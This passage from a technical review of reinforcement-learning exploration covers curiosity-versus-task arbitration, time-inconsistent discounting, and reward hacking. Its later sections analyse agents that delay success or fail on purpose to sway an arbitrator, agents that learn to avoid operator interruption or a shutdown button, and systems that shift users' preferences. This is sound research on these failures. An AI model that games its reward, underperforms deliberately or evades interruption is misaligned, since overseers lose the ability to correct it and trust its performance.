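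Too much persistence can also leave less time for exploring. The researchers next interrupted the animals while they ate or drank and forced them to go to a different source. With a latch of 100, one interruption per activity cut exploring from 2,037 steps to 1,119, three cut it to 57, and five cut it to zero, because an animal that had almost finished eating would cross the world for the last few bites. The best remedy was to reconsider priorities at every interruption and count a need as met if the store was above 200. The animals then explored for 1,723, 1,458 and 1,222 steps with one, three and five interruptions. The animals didn't learn, so the experiment shows how latches affect the use of time but not whether they help an agent find rewards.

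People may use something similar. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, report that adults and children tend to stick with a chosen goal even before they have invested in it. They suggest that this apparent stubbornness avoids the effort of switching and protects long-term goals from passing temptations. They also cite the philosophical view that reconsidering an intention takes more evidence than forming it, which amounts to having two unequal thresholds.

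In *Learning actionable information landscapes for multimodal active sensing in hawkmoths*, Sharafeldin, Sponberg and colleagues (2026) used unequal thresholds in a learning agent. The agent has to find the small opening at the center of a simulated flower, as a hawkmoth does with its proboscis. Its exploring policy receives a reward for reducing uncertainty about the flower, and its exploiting policy receives 10 for reaching the nectar and −0.01 for any other step. On funnel-shaped flowers with a cross pattern, the agent explores until a smoothed measure of its uncertainty falls below 470, and resumes exploring only if the measure rises above 590.

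On three of the four kinds of flower, this agent learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. On flat flowers without a pattern, the two ended up about equal. The switching agent also beat one that switched once, at a preset time. Its advantage was less reliable when conditions changed after training, and other methods did better on funnel-shaped flowers with degraded vision. The sum may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose its weight to give a similar level of uncertainty rather than the best score. They also didn't compare two thresholds with one, so the experiment is better evidence for switching on uncertainty than for hysteresis.

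Sharafeldin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for each kind of flower, but an agent can also learn them. In *Learning When to Switch* (2025), a Q-learner decided when to change from a fixed search pattern to a standard path-planning algorithm, based on how much of a maze it had covered and its distance from the goal. It did 23 to 55 per cent better than fixed rules in mazes from 16×16 to 128×128. Neither policy was learned, which makes the problem much easier than choosing between a task policy and a curiosity policy that are both still changing.

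### Four time scales

The most systematic study of timing is *When Should Agents Explore?*, a DeepMind paper by Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021). It points out that researchers have mostly asked how much an agent should explore and by what method, and rarely when. It gives the example of learning to ride a bicycle, where it makes sense to set aside a stretch of time. Turning a pedal once every few minutes during the day would add up to the same amount of practice but teach very little.

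They distinguish four time scales:

- Step level: the agent decides at each step whether to explore, as in ε-greedy exploration.
- Intra-episodic: the agent explores for several steps at a time, but for less than a whole episode.
- Episode level: the agent explores or exploits for a whole episode.
- Experiment level: the agent explores throughout training, and the researchers evaluate a separate greedy policy.

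Intra-episodic exploration had received the least attention, so Pîslar and colleagues concentrated on it. They tried two ways of exploring, moving at random and following a policy trained on the RND bonus alone. While exploiting, the agent took the actions it estimated would earn the most task reward.

The rule for starting to explore has to differ from the rule for stopping, because otherwise the agent would spend about half its time exploring, which is usually too much. In most variants, an exploring period lasted 1, 10 or 100 steps, and a separate mechanism decided when the next one began.

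### Blind and informed triggers

A blind trigger ignores what is happening to the agent. It may start an exploring period after every 100 steps of exploiting, for example, or start one with a probability of 0.01 at each step. An informed trigger depends on a signal that the agent computes as it acts. Pîslar and colleagues mainly used the value promise discrepancy, which measures how far events have departed from the agent's earlier estimate. For the last k steps, it is

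D = |V(s_{t−k}) − (discounted rewards received since then) − γ^k·V(s_t)|.

V(s_{t−k}) is the return the agent expected k steps ago. The other two terms are what it has received since and what it still expects, both discounted back to that moment. (The printed formula discounts the earliest of the k rewards most heavily, which is presumably a slip.)

Suppose that ten steps ago the agent expected a return of 0.9, that γ is 0.99 and that no reward has arrived since. If the agent now expects 0.995, the two estimates agree and D is close to zero, because 0.99^10 × 0.995 is about 0.9. If it now expects only 0.5, D is about 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. A large D suggests that the agent doesn't understand this part of the environment well, so this may be a good time to explore. D is an absolute value, so doing better than expected raises it as much as doing worse.

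A fixed threshold for D would not work well across games, because D depends on the size of the rewards and tends to shrink as the agent learns. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the threshold adjust itself, a mechanism they call homeostasis. The designer sets only a target rate ρ, the average share of steps at which a switch should occur. At each step the agent standardizes the signal, using a running mean and standard deviation, and takes the exponential:

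x⁺ = exp[(D − mean of D)/(standard deviation of D)].

It then starts exploring with probability

ρ·x⁺/(running average of x⁺),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose ρ is 0.01 and the running average of x⁺ is 1.65, its expected value if D follows a bell curve. When D is at its mean, x⁺ is 1 and the chance of a switch is about 0.6 per cent. When D is two standard deviations above the mean, x⁺ is 7.4 and the chance is about 4.5 per cent. If all the rewards became ten times larger, these probabilities would be the same once the running averages had caught up.

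If the value estimates are all zero before the agent has found any task reward, the formula gives D = 0 and x⁺ = 1 at every step, so the agent starts exploring with probability ρ. The informed trigger then works exactly like a blind one. It still starts periods of exploration, but it cannot guide where the agent explores.

The method still needs a target rate, and Pîslar and colleagues usually let a bandit algorithm choose it for each episode from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, using the episode's return as feedback.

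### Results on seven Atari games

Pîslar and colleagues tested these ideas on seven Atari games, five of them considered hard to explore, with three runs per game and about 2 billion frames per run. All the agents used R2D2, a distributed form of Q-learning with memory. The main intra-episodic version explored for ten steps at a time. It used an informed trigger, and a bandit chose the rate.

Averaged over the seven games, this version scored higher than step-level and episode-level exploration, whether the agent explored randomly or with RND. In the RND tests, the step-level agent used the ordinary sum of task reward and bonus, so the result is also evidence that sustained periods of exploration work better than blending the two rewards at every step. Three runs on seven games are too few to be conclusive, especially since the best version differed from game to game.

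The total amount of exploring did not predict the score well. In most games, the agent needed to explore for far less than half the time, but the version that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* used the same rule for starting and stopping, and so explored a great deal. Starting an episode in exploring mode reliably helped in some games and hurt in others. In *Frostbite*, where random moves can easily kill the player, a blind trigger that fired at random did better than one that counted steps. The researchers suggest that chance occasionally produces an episode with few random moves, which gets further than usual.

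The evidence for informed triggers is weaker than the evidence for sustained periods. When Pîslar and colleagues held the amount of exploring at 10 per cent and the length of each period at ten steps, the informed trigger did better than the blind one in *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*. In a wider comparison where bandits could adjust the timing, it was clearly ahead only in *Frostbite*. In an early test, a trigger based on disagreement between two value estimates seemed to work better than value promise, so it is far from clear which signal is best.

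Later work has extended the approach. In *An Autonomous Non-monolithic Agent with Multi-mode Exploration based on Options Framework* (2023), Kim, Xuan and colleagues let the agent choose between several modes. They treat each mode as an option, a behaviour that lasts for a number of steps, and report better results than an earlier switching method. *A Non-Monolithic Policy Approach of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses separate agents for exploring and exploiting in learners that train on stored data before they start to act.

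### Scheduled Intrinsic Drive

An earlier method also follows one motive for a sustained period, but with an even simpler rule for switching. In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (SID), Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent trained on a sum of rewards neither explores nor pursues the task resolutely. Their agent learns one policy for task reward and another for the bonus. It divides each episode into up to eight periods and picks one of the two policies at random for each. Both policies learn off-policy from all the data.

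Zhang and colleagues paired SID with their own bonus, successor feature control (SFC). For each state, the agent learns to predict which features of the environment it will meet later, and the bonus is large when one step changes this prediction a lot. Going through a doorway tends to earn a large bonus, because what the agent sees next depends heavily on which side of the door it is on.

In a test called AppleDistractions, the agent started between two corridors. One contained apples worth 0.05 each, and the other had a single reward of 1 at the far end. An episode lasted up to 1,350 steps, so each period lasted about 169 steps. Agents trained on a sum of rewards often just collected the apples. SID with SFC was the only agent that learned to reach the large reward in all three runs. Scheduling also helped with ICM and RND, because the apples don't count during an exploring period and the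 agent can walk past them. Once it has found the large reward, the task policy can learn from that experience.

Scheduling was less successful in FlytrapEscape, a maze of four rooms with exits that are very hard to find by chance. SID with SFC solved it in all three runs, while an agent trained on the sum of task reward and SFC failed in at least one. But with ICM, the sum worked in one run and scheduling in none, and scheduling didn't help with RND either. Until the agent finds a reward, its task policy has learned nothing and moves more or less at random, so SID spends about half its time on random moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest these moves help with SFC because the bonus leads the agent to a doorway and random moves then take it into the next room. The other bonuses don't favor doorways in the same way.

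Zhang and colleagues compared SID's random scheduler with strict alternation between the two policies, a scheduler learned from task reward, and one that explored whenever the estimated task value was low. None of these alternatives was consistently better. Together with the mixed results for informed triggers, this suggests that giving each motive an uninterrupted stretch of time matters more than choosing exactly when the stretch begins.

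### Work and play

An agent that follows through on its decisions may still want something different tomorrow from what it planned today. An agent is dynamically consistent if the action it prefers today for tomorrow is the one it will prefer when tomorrow comes. An agent that maximizes a single reward with a constant discount factor is always dynamically consistent, but one that maximizes a sum of two rewards may not be.

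Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play pays 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work pays 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums:

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
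| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so work is worth slightly more.

The next day, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, and the best plan is again to play now and start work the day after. An agent that makes a new plan every day therefore always plays. Judged from the first day, always playing is worth 1.00, less than a third of the value of the plan it made that day. An agent that foresees this still plays, because today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's and playing today is better than working today.

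A standard guarantee of reinforcement learning also fails in this example. Normally, if an agent has exact values for its current policy and switches to the actions with the highest values, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Suppose the agent always works. It values continuing to work forever at 3.00, and playing for one day and then working forever at 3.20, so it switches to play. But since every day looks the same, the new policy is to play every day, which has a value of 1.00.

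People show similar reversals. Holton and colleagues describe how someone may plan to cook a healthy dinner and then give in when passing a take-out restaurant, and *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) lists many experiments that found inconsistent preferences over time. Psychologists often model this with a discount rate that is high at first and lower later. The sum in Pitis's example follows the same pattern, because the average weight its two discount factors give to a future reward falls by 30 per cent over the first day but by only about 10 per cent a day in the long run.

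### Why fixed weights cannot solve the problem

Pitis proves that this difficulty doesn't depend on the numbers or on the use of a simple sum. He considers an agent whose ranking of possible futures depends only on its current state and not on how it got there. The axioms amount to the following:

- Expected utility: the agent ranks uncertain futures according to the standard axioms of rational choice.
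- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers one continuation to another before it takes a step, it still does afterwards.
- Horizon continuity: changes in the very distant future have a vanishing effect on the value of a plan.
- Unanimity: if every objective is indifferent between two futures, so is the agent.

If the objectives may have different discount factors, no way of combining them satisfies all four axioms in general.

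The core of the proof is short. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, expected utility and unanimity together mean that the agent must rank futures by a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Let V_E and V_I be the task value and the curiosity value of a future that starts tomorrow. Tomorrow, the agent will rank such futures by

w_E·V_E + w_I·V_I,

where w_E and w_I are the weights. Today, each value is one step further away, so the agent ranks the same futures by

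w_E·γ_E·V_E + w_I·γ_I·V_I.

The two rankings agree for every pair of futures only if γ_E = γ_I or one of the weights is zero. Suppose the weights are equal, the discount factors are those from the example, and one future has a task value of 1 while the other has a curiosity value of 1.5. The agent prefers the first future today, when the two count for 0.9 and 0.75, but will prefer the second tomorrow, when they count for 1 and 1.5.

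The theorem on modular arbitrators in the previous section arises from comparing rewards on different scales. Pitis's result holds even when the rewards share a scale, because it comes from how they are discounted over time. If the discount factors are equal and the weights are fixed, the sum has a single discount factor and that problem disappears.

### Remembering the plan

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so in the example this is the same as keeping the weight on work fixed and multiplying the weight on play by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 every day. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.56 ≈ 0.28 against 0.3 for work, so the agent works, as it had planned. On the third day, play is worth 0.15. The agent plays once and then works forever,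 which is worth 3.20.

This reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the present state and action. The same day of play counts for 0.5 or 0.28 depending on when the agent made its plan. But the agent doesn't have to store its whole history, because one extra number per objective is enough to track the weights.

Under this remedy, the objective with the higher discount factor takes a growing share of the total weight for as long as the agent runs. Pitis therefore also considers weaker forms of commitment, in which the agent sticks to a plan for only N steps or lets the influence of its earlier preferences fade. In the example, an agent that makes a new plan every N days plays on one day in N. Judged from the first day, this is worth 2.09 for N = 2, 2.78 for N = 5 and 3.04 for N = 10, so even a short commitment recovers much of the loss. The minimum durations that designers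 use to prevent dithering have some of the same effect.

### Curiosity with its own discount factor

Pitis's theorem applies directly to an agent that has a single policy but discounts task reward and bonus differently. An example is the RND agent of Burda and colleagues, which has two value heads and uses discount factors of 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. Relative to task reward, a bonus loses about 0.9 per cent of its weight with each step of delay and half over 77 steps.

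Suppose this agent approaches a fork. A task reward of 1 is behind a locked door on the left, and a bonus of 1.5 (with λ already included) is on the right. From 60 steps away, the task reward is worth 0.94 and the bonus 0.82, so the agent prefers left. The preference reverses about 45 steps from the fork, and the agent goes right when it arrives.

If a key to the door lies 60 steps from the fork, an agent whose estimates assume it will stick to its plan picks up the key and then never uses it. An on-policy learner such as PPO bases its estimates on its actual behavior, so after enough training they reflect that it will turn right, and it leaves the key. But it still ends up with the result it ranked lower at the start.

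Giving both rewards the same discount factor would make the agent consistent, and Pîslar and colleagues used 0.997 for both. But the RND agent did worse on *Montezuma's Revenge* with 0.999 for both, so a shared factor isn't always better. That change also made the agent look much further ahead for novelty, so the result doesn't show how much the inconsistency itself hurts performance. It does suggest that inconsistency can hurt less than a poorly chosen discount factor.

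Pitis's full remedy would work badly for this agent. The weight on curiosity would shrink by a factor of 0.99/0.999 at every step, falling to about 1 per cent of its starting value after 500 steps. An episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last for thousands of steps, and the agent usually reaches new rooms late in an episode, when the weight on curiosity would be close to zero. Resetting the weights every few hundred steps would avoid this, but the agent would occasionally change its plans.

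Separate policies also reduce the problem. Each of SID's policies is trained on one reward with one discount factor, so each is consistent even if the discount factors differ. Only the behaviour during training is inconsistent, because it alternates between the policies.

### Changes between updates and within an episode

Weights that change over time can also make an agent inconsistent, even if the discount factors are equal. Whether they do depends on when the weights change and what they multiply.

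A decay schedule changes λ gradually over training, and EIPO adjusts its weight between stages of training. The agent may favour novelty in its tenth episode and task reward in its ten-thousandth, but when episodes are short compared with training, few plans last long enough for the weight to change much. With Yuan and colleagues' decay rate, λ falls by less than 2 per cent over a 640-step episode. The agent still has to correct its old value estimates, but this learning problem would remain even if its preferences within each episode were perfectly consistent.

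Within an episode, whether the agent stays consistent depends on whether the weight multiplies each reward or an estimate of future rewards. Suppose the weight on curiosity is 1 in the first room and 0.5 in the second, and the second room offers a choice between a task reward of 1 and a curiosity bonus of 1.5. ACWI, the method of Nguyen and Nguyen, multiplies each bonus by the weight for the state where the agent earns it. The bonus therefore counts for 0.75 whether the agent is planning from the first room or already in the second, and the agent prefers the task reward in both. As long as each state's weight stays fixed, the weights are part of the reward.

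GRACIAS, the arbitrator of Gupta and colleagues, multiplies each module's entire estimate of future reward by the weight for the agent's current state. In the first room the bonus counts for 1.5, so the agent pursues it. In the second room the same bonus counts for 0.75, so the agent takes the task reward instead. If it had given something up in the first room to prepare for the bonus, that sacrifice would have been wasted. An arbitrator that learns from the overall reward can learn to avoid such reversals where they reduce that reward, but the weighting rule itself does not prevent them.

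Switching between policies is the extreme case, since the weight on curiosity jumps between 0 and 1. An exploring period can undo the task policy's recent progress, for example by using up a key on the wrong door. Pîslar and colleagues see an advantage in mixing policies this way, because the agent can reach places that neither policy would reach acting alone from the start. Their scores come from separate runs in which only the greedy task policy acts, so reversals during training affect the scores only through the data they produce.

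## Reward hacking when the weighting can be influenced

Some arbitrators rely on signals that the agent's own actions produce. EIPO changes the weight on curiosity according to the agent's task returns, and SEREN's switcher picks a policy according to how uncertain the agent's value estimates are. The agent can therefore influence whether curiosity or task reward guides its later behavior. This means it can hack a mixed reward either by collecting the curiosity bonus instead of doing the task or by acting so that the arbitrator keeps favoring a particular motive.

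### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking by comparing how two rewards rank policies. A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′),

where J_1 and J_2 are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that pays for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It treats some unequal results as equal, but never ranks a worse one higher.

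For a curious agent, the two rewards are the task reward and the mixed reward, with J_{E+I} = J_E + λ·J_I. In the room with the exit and the loop, an agent that goes round n times and then leaves has a task return J_E of 0.9^n and a bonus return J_I of 2·(1 − 0.9^n). So J_I = 2 − 2·J_E, and the mixed return is 2λ + (1 − 2λ)·J_E. When λ is below 0.5, the mixed return rises with the task return, and the two rewards are unhackable. When λ is above 0.5, the mixed return falls as the task return rises, so the mixed reward reverses the task reward's ranking of these policies.

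Few environments have such a clean threshold. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a pair of rewards is unhackable across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, then the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order (unless one of them gives all policies the same return). A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. Two such sums can avoid ranking some policies in opposite orders over a whole range of policies only if they rise and fall together. For the mixed reward, this means J_I must equal c·J_E + d for some constants c and d, with 1 + λc above zero. In the room, c is −2 and d is 2. Policy-invariant bonuses satisfy the condition with c = 0, but there is usually no reason to expect a novelty bonus to satisfy it.

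Suppose the room also has a side door that ends the episode with a task reward of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.5. At λ = 0.3, leaving by the exit is still the best policy under both rewards. But going round the loop twice before taking the exit has a higher task return than the side door (0.81 against 0.80) and a lower mixed return (0.92 against 0.95). The pair of rewards is now hackable, and by the theorem it stays hackable however small λ is. An agent that is still learning could switch from the loop route to the side door, raising its mixed return while getting slightly worse at the task.

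A loss of 0.01 hardly matters, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than a set amount. They also note that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, since training may never pass through the policies concerned. The result assumes a finite environment and a reward that is fixed for each state and action, so it applies to a fading bonus only as it stands at one moment.

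Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies helps, because a small enough λ then can't reverse any strict preference. If the agent can only take the exit, take the side door or loop forever, the mixed reward ranks the three correctly up to λ = 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, on a finite set of policies, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some nontrivial reward that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The original room shows why this condition is needed. If the agent can only leave at once or loop forever, any two rewards that each rank one of these policies above the other give either the same ranking or opposite rankings.

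Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as two conditions. A written reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but its best policy earns less true reward than that reference policy. Suppose the reference policy tosses a coin between the exit and the loop, which gives a task return of about 0.91. At λ = 0.51, the mixed reward correlates perfectly with the task reward under this policy, but its best policy loops forever and earns no task reward, so the mixed reward is hackable. With the side door and λ = 0.3, the best policy still takes the exit, so the mixed reward isn't hackable. This definition is closer to what a designer would worry about, but it doesn't cover the policies an agent passes through on the way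 to the best one.

### Delaying success to stay curious

Experiments show the first kind of hacking clearly. Examples include the noisy TV and the moving dots that distracted Chen and colleagues' RND agents. The problem isn't specific to curiosity. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which flawed rewards written for nine settings led to hacking in five.

The second kind needs an arbitrator that responds to the agent. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps. At each step the agent can either finish the task, which pays 1 and is possible only once, or look at something new, which earns a bonus of 0.2. The arbitrator gives curiosity a high weight while task success is low: λ is 1 until the agent finishes the task and 0 afterwards. (One of the schedulers that Zhang and colleagues tried follows a similar rule.) Once λ is 0, the agent has nothing left to earn and stops looking. With γ = 0.9, the returns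 are:

| Task finished at | Task return | Total with λ fixed at 1 | Total when λ drops after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| Step 5 | 0.66 | 1.83 | 1.34 |
| Step 10 | 0.39 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Never | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

With a fixed weight, the agent's best strategy is to finish the task at once and explore for the other nine steps. The responsive arbitrator makes it better to delay success until the last step, which cuts the task return from 1 to 0.39. The bonus does not reduce the task return under a fixed weight, so the whole loss comes from the arbitrator's rule, which was meant to shift the agent towards its task.

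The agent gains from delay only if its actions affect the signal that the arbitrator uses and its horizon extends past the change in weight. In this example, delaying success by one step gains 0.2 and loses 1 − γ, so γ must be above 0.8. The agent must also value later rewards by its present motive, under which bonuses count in full. An agent that already judged its future by λ = 0, the weight it will end up with, would finish at once.

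Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their reward while acting on it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to end up with. In one of their examples, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker (worth 10) or a doctor (worth 1), and then adopts the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, choosing whom to ask means choosing the career. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.

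In these terms, the responsive arbitrator is riggable, while a schedule that depends only on elapsed time is uninfluenceable. Such a schedule can't adapt to the agent's progress, but the agent can't exploit it either. Armstrong and colleagues also show that a riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward it might end up with. In the ten-step example, the agent delays finishing, although finishing at once and then looking around would be better at both λ = 0 (1 against 0.39) and λ = 1 (2.10 against 1.61).

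Making the expected reward independent of the agent's actions isn't always enough to prevent reward hacking. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An arbitrator that picks a motive at random is therefore safe only if the agent can't change which motive goes with which situation.

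### When the reward itself can change

The delaying agent protects its current weight, but an agent can also gain by changing its weight if it counts each reward at the weight in force when the reward arrives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems that can change people's preferences. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at 100. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, while one that uses his original preferences throughout won't, however far ahead it plans.

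The weight λ can take the place of Bob's state of mind. Bonuses are never negative, so the same behaviour earns more at a higher weight. Suppose an agent with λ = 0 earns an average of 0.1 per step from its task. If it fails often enough, the arbitrator will permanently raise λ to 1, and looking around will then earn 0.2 per step. Carroll and colleagues prove that a deterministic, irreversible change that leads to a higher average reward is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. An agent trained on reward at whatever weight the arbitrator sets would therefore earn the most by failing on purpose, whereas an agent that judged the future by its present weight of 0 would have no reason to do so.

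Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but may create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust later. A system chooses clickbait if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans further ahead.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds a serious drawback in each. Some reward the system for unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that in many cases the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. One rule judges every outcome by a single set of preferences. This is hard to justify for people, because someone has to decide which of a person's preferences are the right ones. The choice is much easier for a curious agent, since the designers added the curiosity bonus to help with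 the task and can judge every outcome by task reward. They still have to decide how to make the agent explore.

### Whether training can select for delay

Many of the methods described earlier keep the weight fixed for as far ahead as the learner looks. EIPO adjusts its weight between stages of training, and Agent57's bandit picks a policy before each episode. Suppose the arbitrator in the ten-step example also waits until an episode ends, and sets λ to 0 for the next one if the agent succeeded. λ is then 1 throughout the first episode, so finishing at once has the highest return, and training pushes the agent towards success.

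There would still be something to gain from failing. Judged at λ = 1, failing in the first episode and succeeding in the second is worth about 3.4 over both, against 3.1 for succeeding in both. But a learner whose returns stop at the end of each episode never adds up these totals. (In the RND agent of Burda and colleagues, bonuses carry over from one game to the next, so its horizon can span a change made between games.)

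Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, would call this incentive present but hidden, because the behaviour would raise the agent's reward but the learner doesn't learn to act on it. They tested whether a second layer of training can reveal such incentives. In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the next step, so it should always defect.

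Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents then cooperated, although each learner still had γ = 0. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when population-based training compared them, so it copied them. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

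Even without an outer process, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent rarely changed its action, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when either action earned a higher reward. It therefore credited its current action with the effect of the previous one. A learner could make a similar mistake about an arbitrator if its current behaviour correlates strongly with the past behaviour that set the current weight.

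Selection would favor delay if it scored agents by the reward they receive, but not if it scored them by task return. When λ changes between episodes in the ten-step example, an agent that always fails keeps λ at 1 and receives 1.30 per episode. If an agent always succeeds, λ soon drops to 0 and the agent receives only 1.00. Agent57's bandit and the weight searches of Chen and colleagues both use task scores, so they select against deliberate failure.

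Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It reduced cooperation to near its original level in most of the simple tests. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy but also shifted users' interests further.

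These experiments support the general claim that selection can make an agent respond to an incentive that the basic learner ignores, but they didn't involve a curiosity bonus or an arbitrator. The delayed-success example is only a calculation of what an optimal agent would do under the stated conditions, which is weaker evidence than a trained agent actually doing it.

### Paying the agent for the change

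Designers who want to keep a responsive arbitrator can try to make the agent indifferent to the arbitrator's decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the problem with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot judges age correctly two thirds of the time, and staff check one guest in a hundred. If it is rewarded for both jobs, its best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which has an expected reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for going by apparent age. The reward for serving drinks depends on an event that the robot can bring about, just as λ depends on the agent's success.

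One of their solutions is to replace the event with a hypothetical one. The robot's reward for serving a drink then depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card, so handing out more wristbands no longer affects that reward. An arbitrator could likewise base λ on how well a fixed reference policy would have done. EIPO doesn't quite do this, because its signal includes the curious policy's returns, and its task-only policy learns partly from the curious policy's data.

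Another solution compensates the agent when its reward changes from R to R′. Just after the change, it receives a single payment of

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could still have earned under the old reward and V(R′) is what it expects to earn under the new one. In the ten-step example, an agent that finishes at step 1 could have collected bonuses worth 1.23 from the next step on, and now expects nothing. The payment is therefore 1.23, or 1.10 after one step of discounting, which raises the total for finishing at once from 1.00 to 2.10. The same calculation raises the total for step 5 from 1.34 to 1.83. Every total returns to its value under a fixed weight, so delay no longer pays.

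Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that with this compensating reward, an agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. Their proof assumes that the change happens at a fixed time and that the agent knows how its environment works. A real agent would have to estimate both values. If it overestimated the reward it would still have earned from curiosity, it would have a reason to trigger the change just to collect the compensation.

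The compensating reward must also be based on the right alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a similar reward for an agent that people can shut down. If the reward equals what the agent would expect to receive once it has reached the shutdown button, the agent may still prefer a route that avoids the button. The paper suggests basing the reward on what the agent would receive by avoiding shutdown.

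### Taking control without changing the reward

An arbitrator can also put another policy in control without changing the agent's reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study the case where human operators interrupt a learning robot this way. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though it won't be interrupted again.

Their small example shows how an agent can learn to avoid interruptions. With γ = 0.5, the best policy passes through a state where an operator may step in, and is worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator steps in at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, while a policy that avoids that state is worth 1.8. Sarsa is on-policy, so its estimates include the interruptions and it learns to stay away. Q-learning is off-policy, so its estimate for the first policy stays at 2.

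Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When an interruption occurs, the changed update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and interruptions that leave it enough freedom to keep trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong don't test these results in experiments.

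An arbitrator that hands control from an exploring policy to a task policy interrupts the exploring policy in this sense. In the ten-step example, suppose the exploring policy uses Q-learning and always learns from the reward at λ = 1, even while the task policy is in control. If it has some experience of looking around after success, it values finishing at once at 2.10 and has no reason to delay. This protection disappears if the arbitrator changes λ in the recorded reward instead, because Q-learning then treats the lost bonuses as part of the task. Methods that train each policy on its own constant reward, as Scheduled Intrinsic Drive does, are safer in this respect than methods that change the weight inside a single reward.

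### The cost of ignoring the arbitrator

Off-policy learning can lead to worse choices when several modules share control, as the two-door example of Q-decomposition showed. Suppose a task module and a curiosity module share the ten-step task, with λ fixed at 1. If both use Q-learning, the summed values are 1.00 + 1.10 = 2.10 for finishing at once and 0.90 + 1.30 = 2.20 for looking around first. The agent therefore puts off the task, even though it has nothing to gain from the arbitrator. With on-policy modules, it would finish at once.

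If the arbitrator removes curiosity's weight after success, an on-policy curiosity module learns to expect no reward once the task is done, so its value for finishing falls to zero. The summed value of finishing at once is then 1.00, compared with 1.61 for looking around until the last step, so the agent delays. To coordinate, the modules have to account for the arbitrator's behavior, which also lets them adapt to being overridden.

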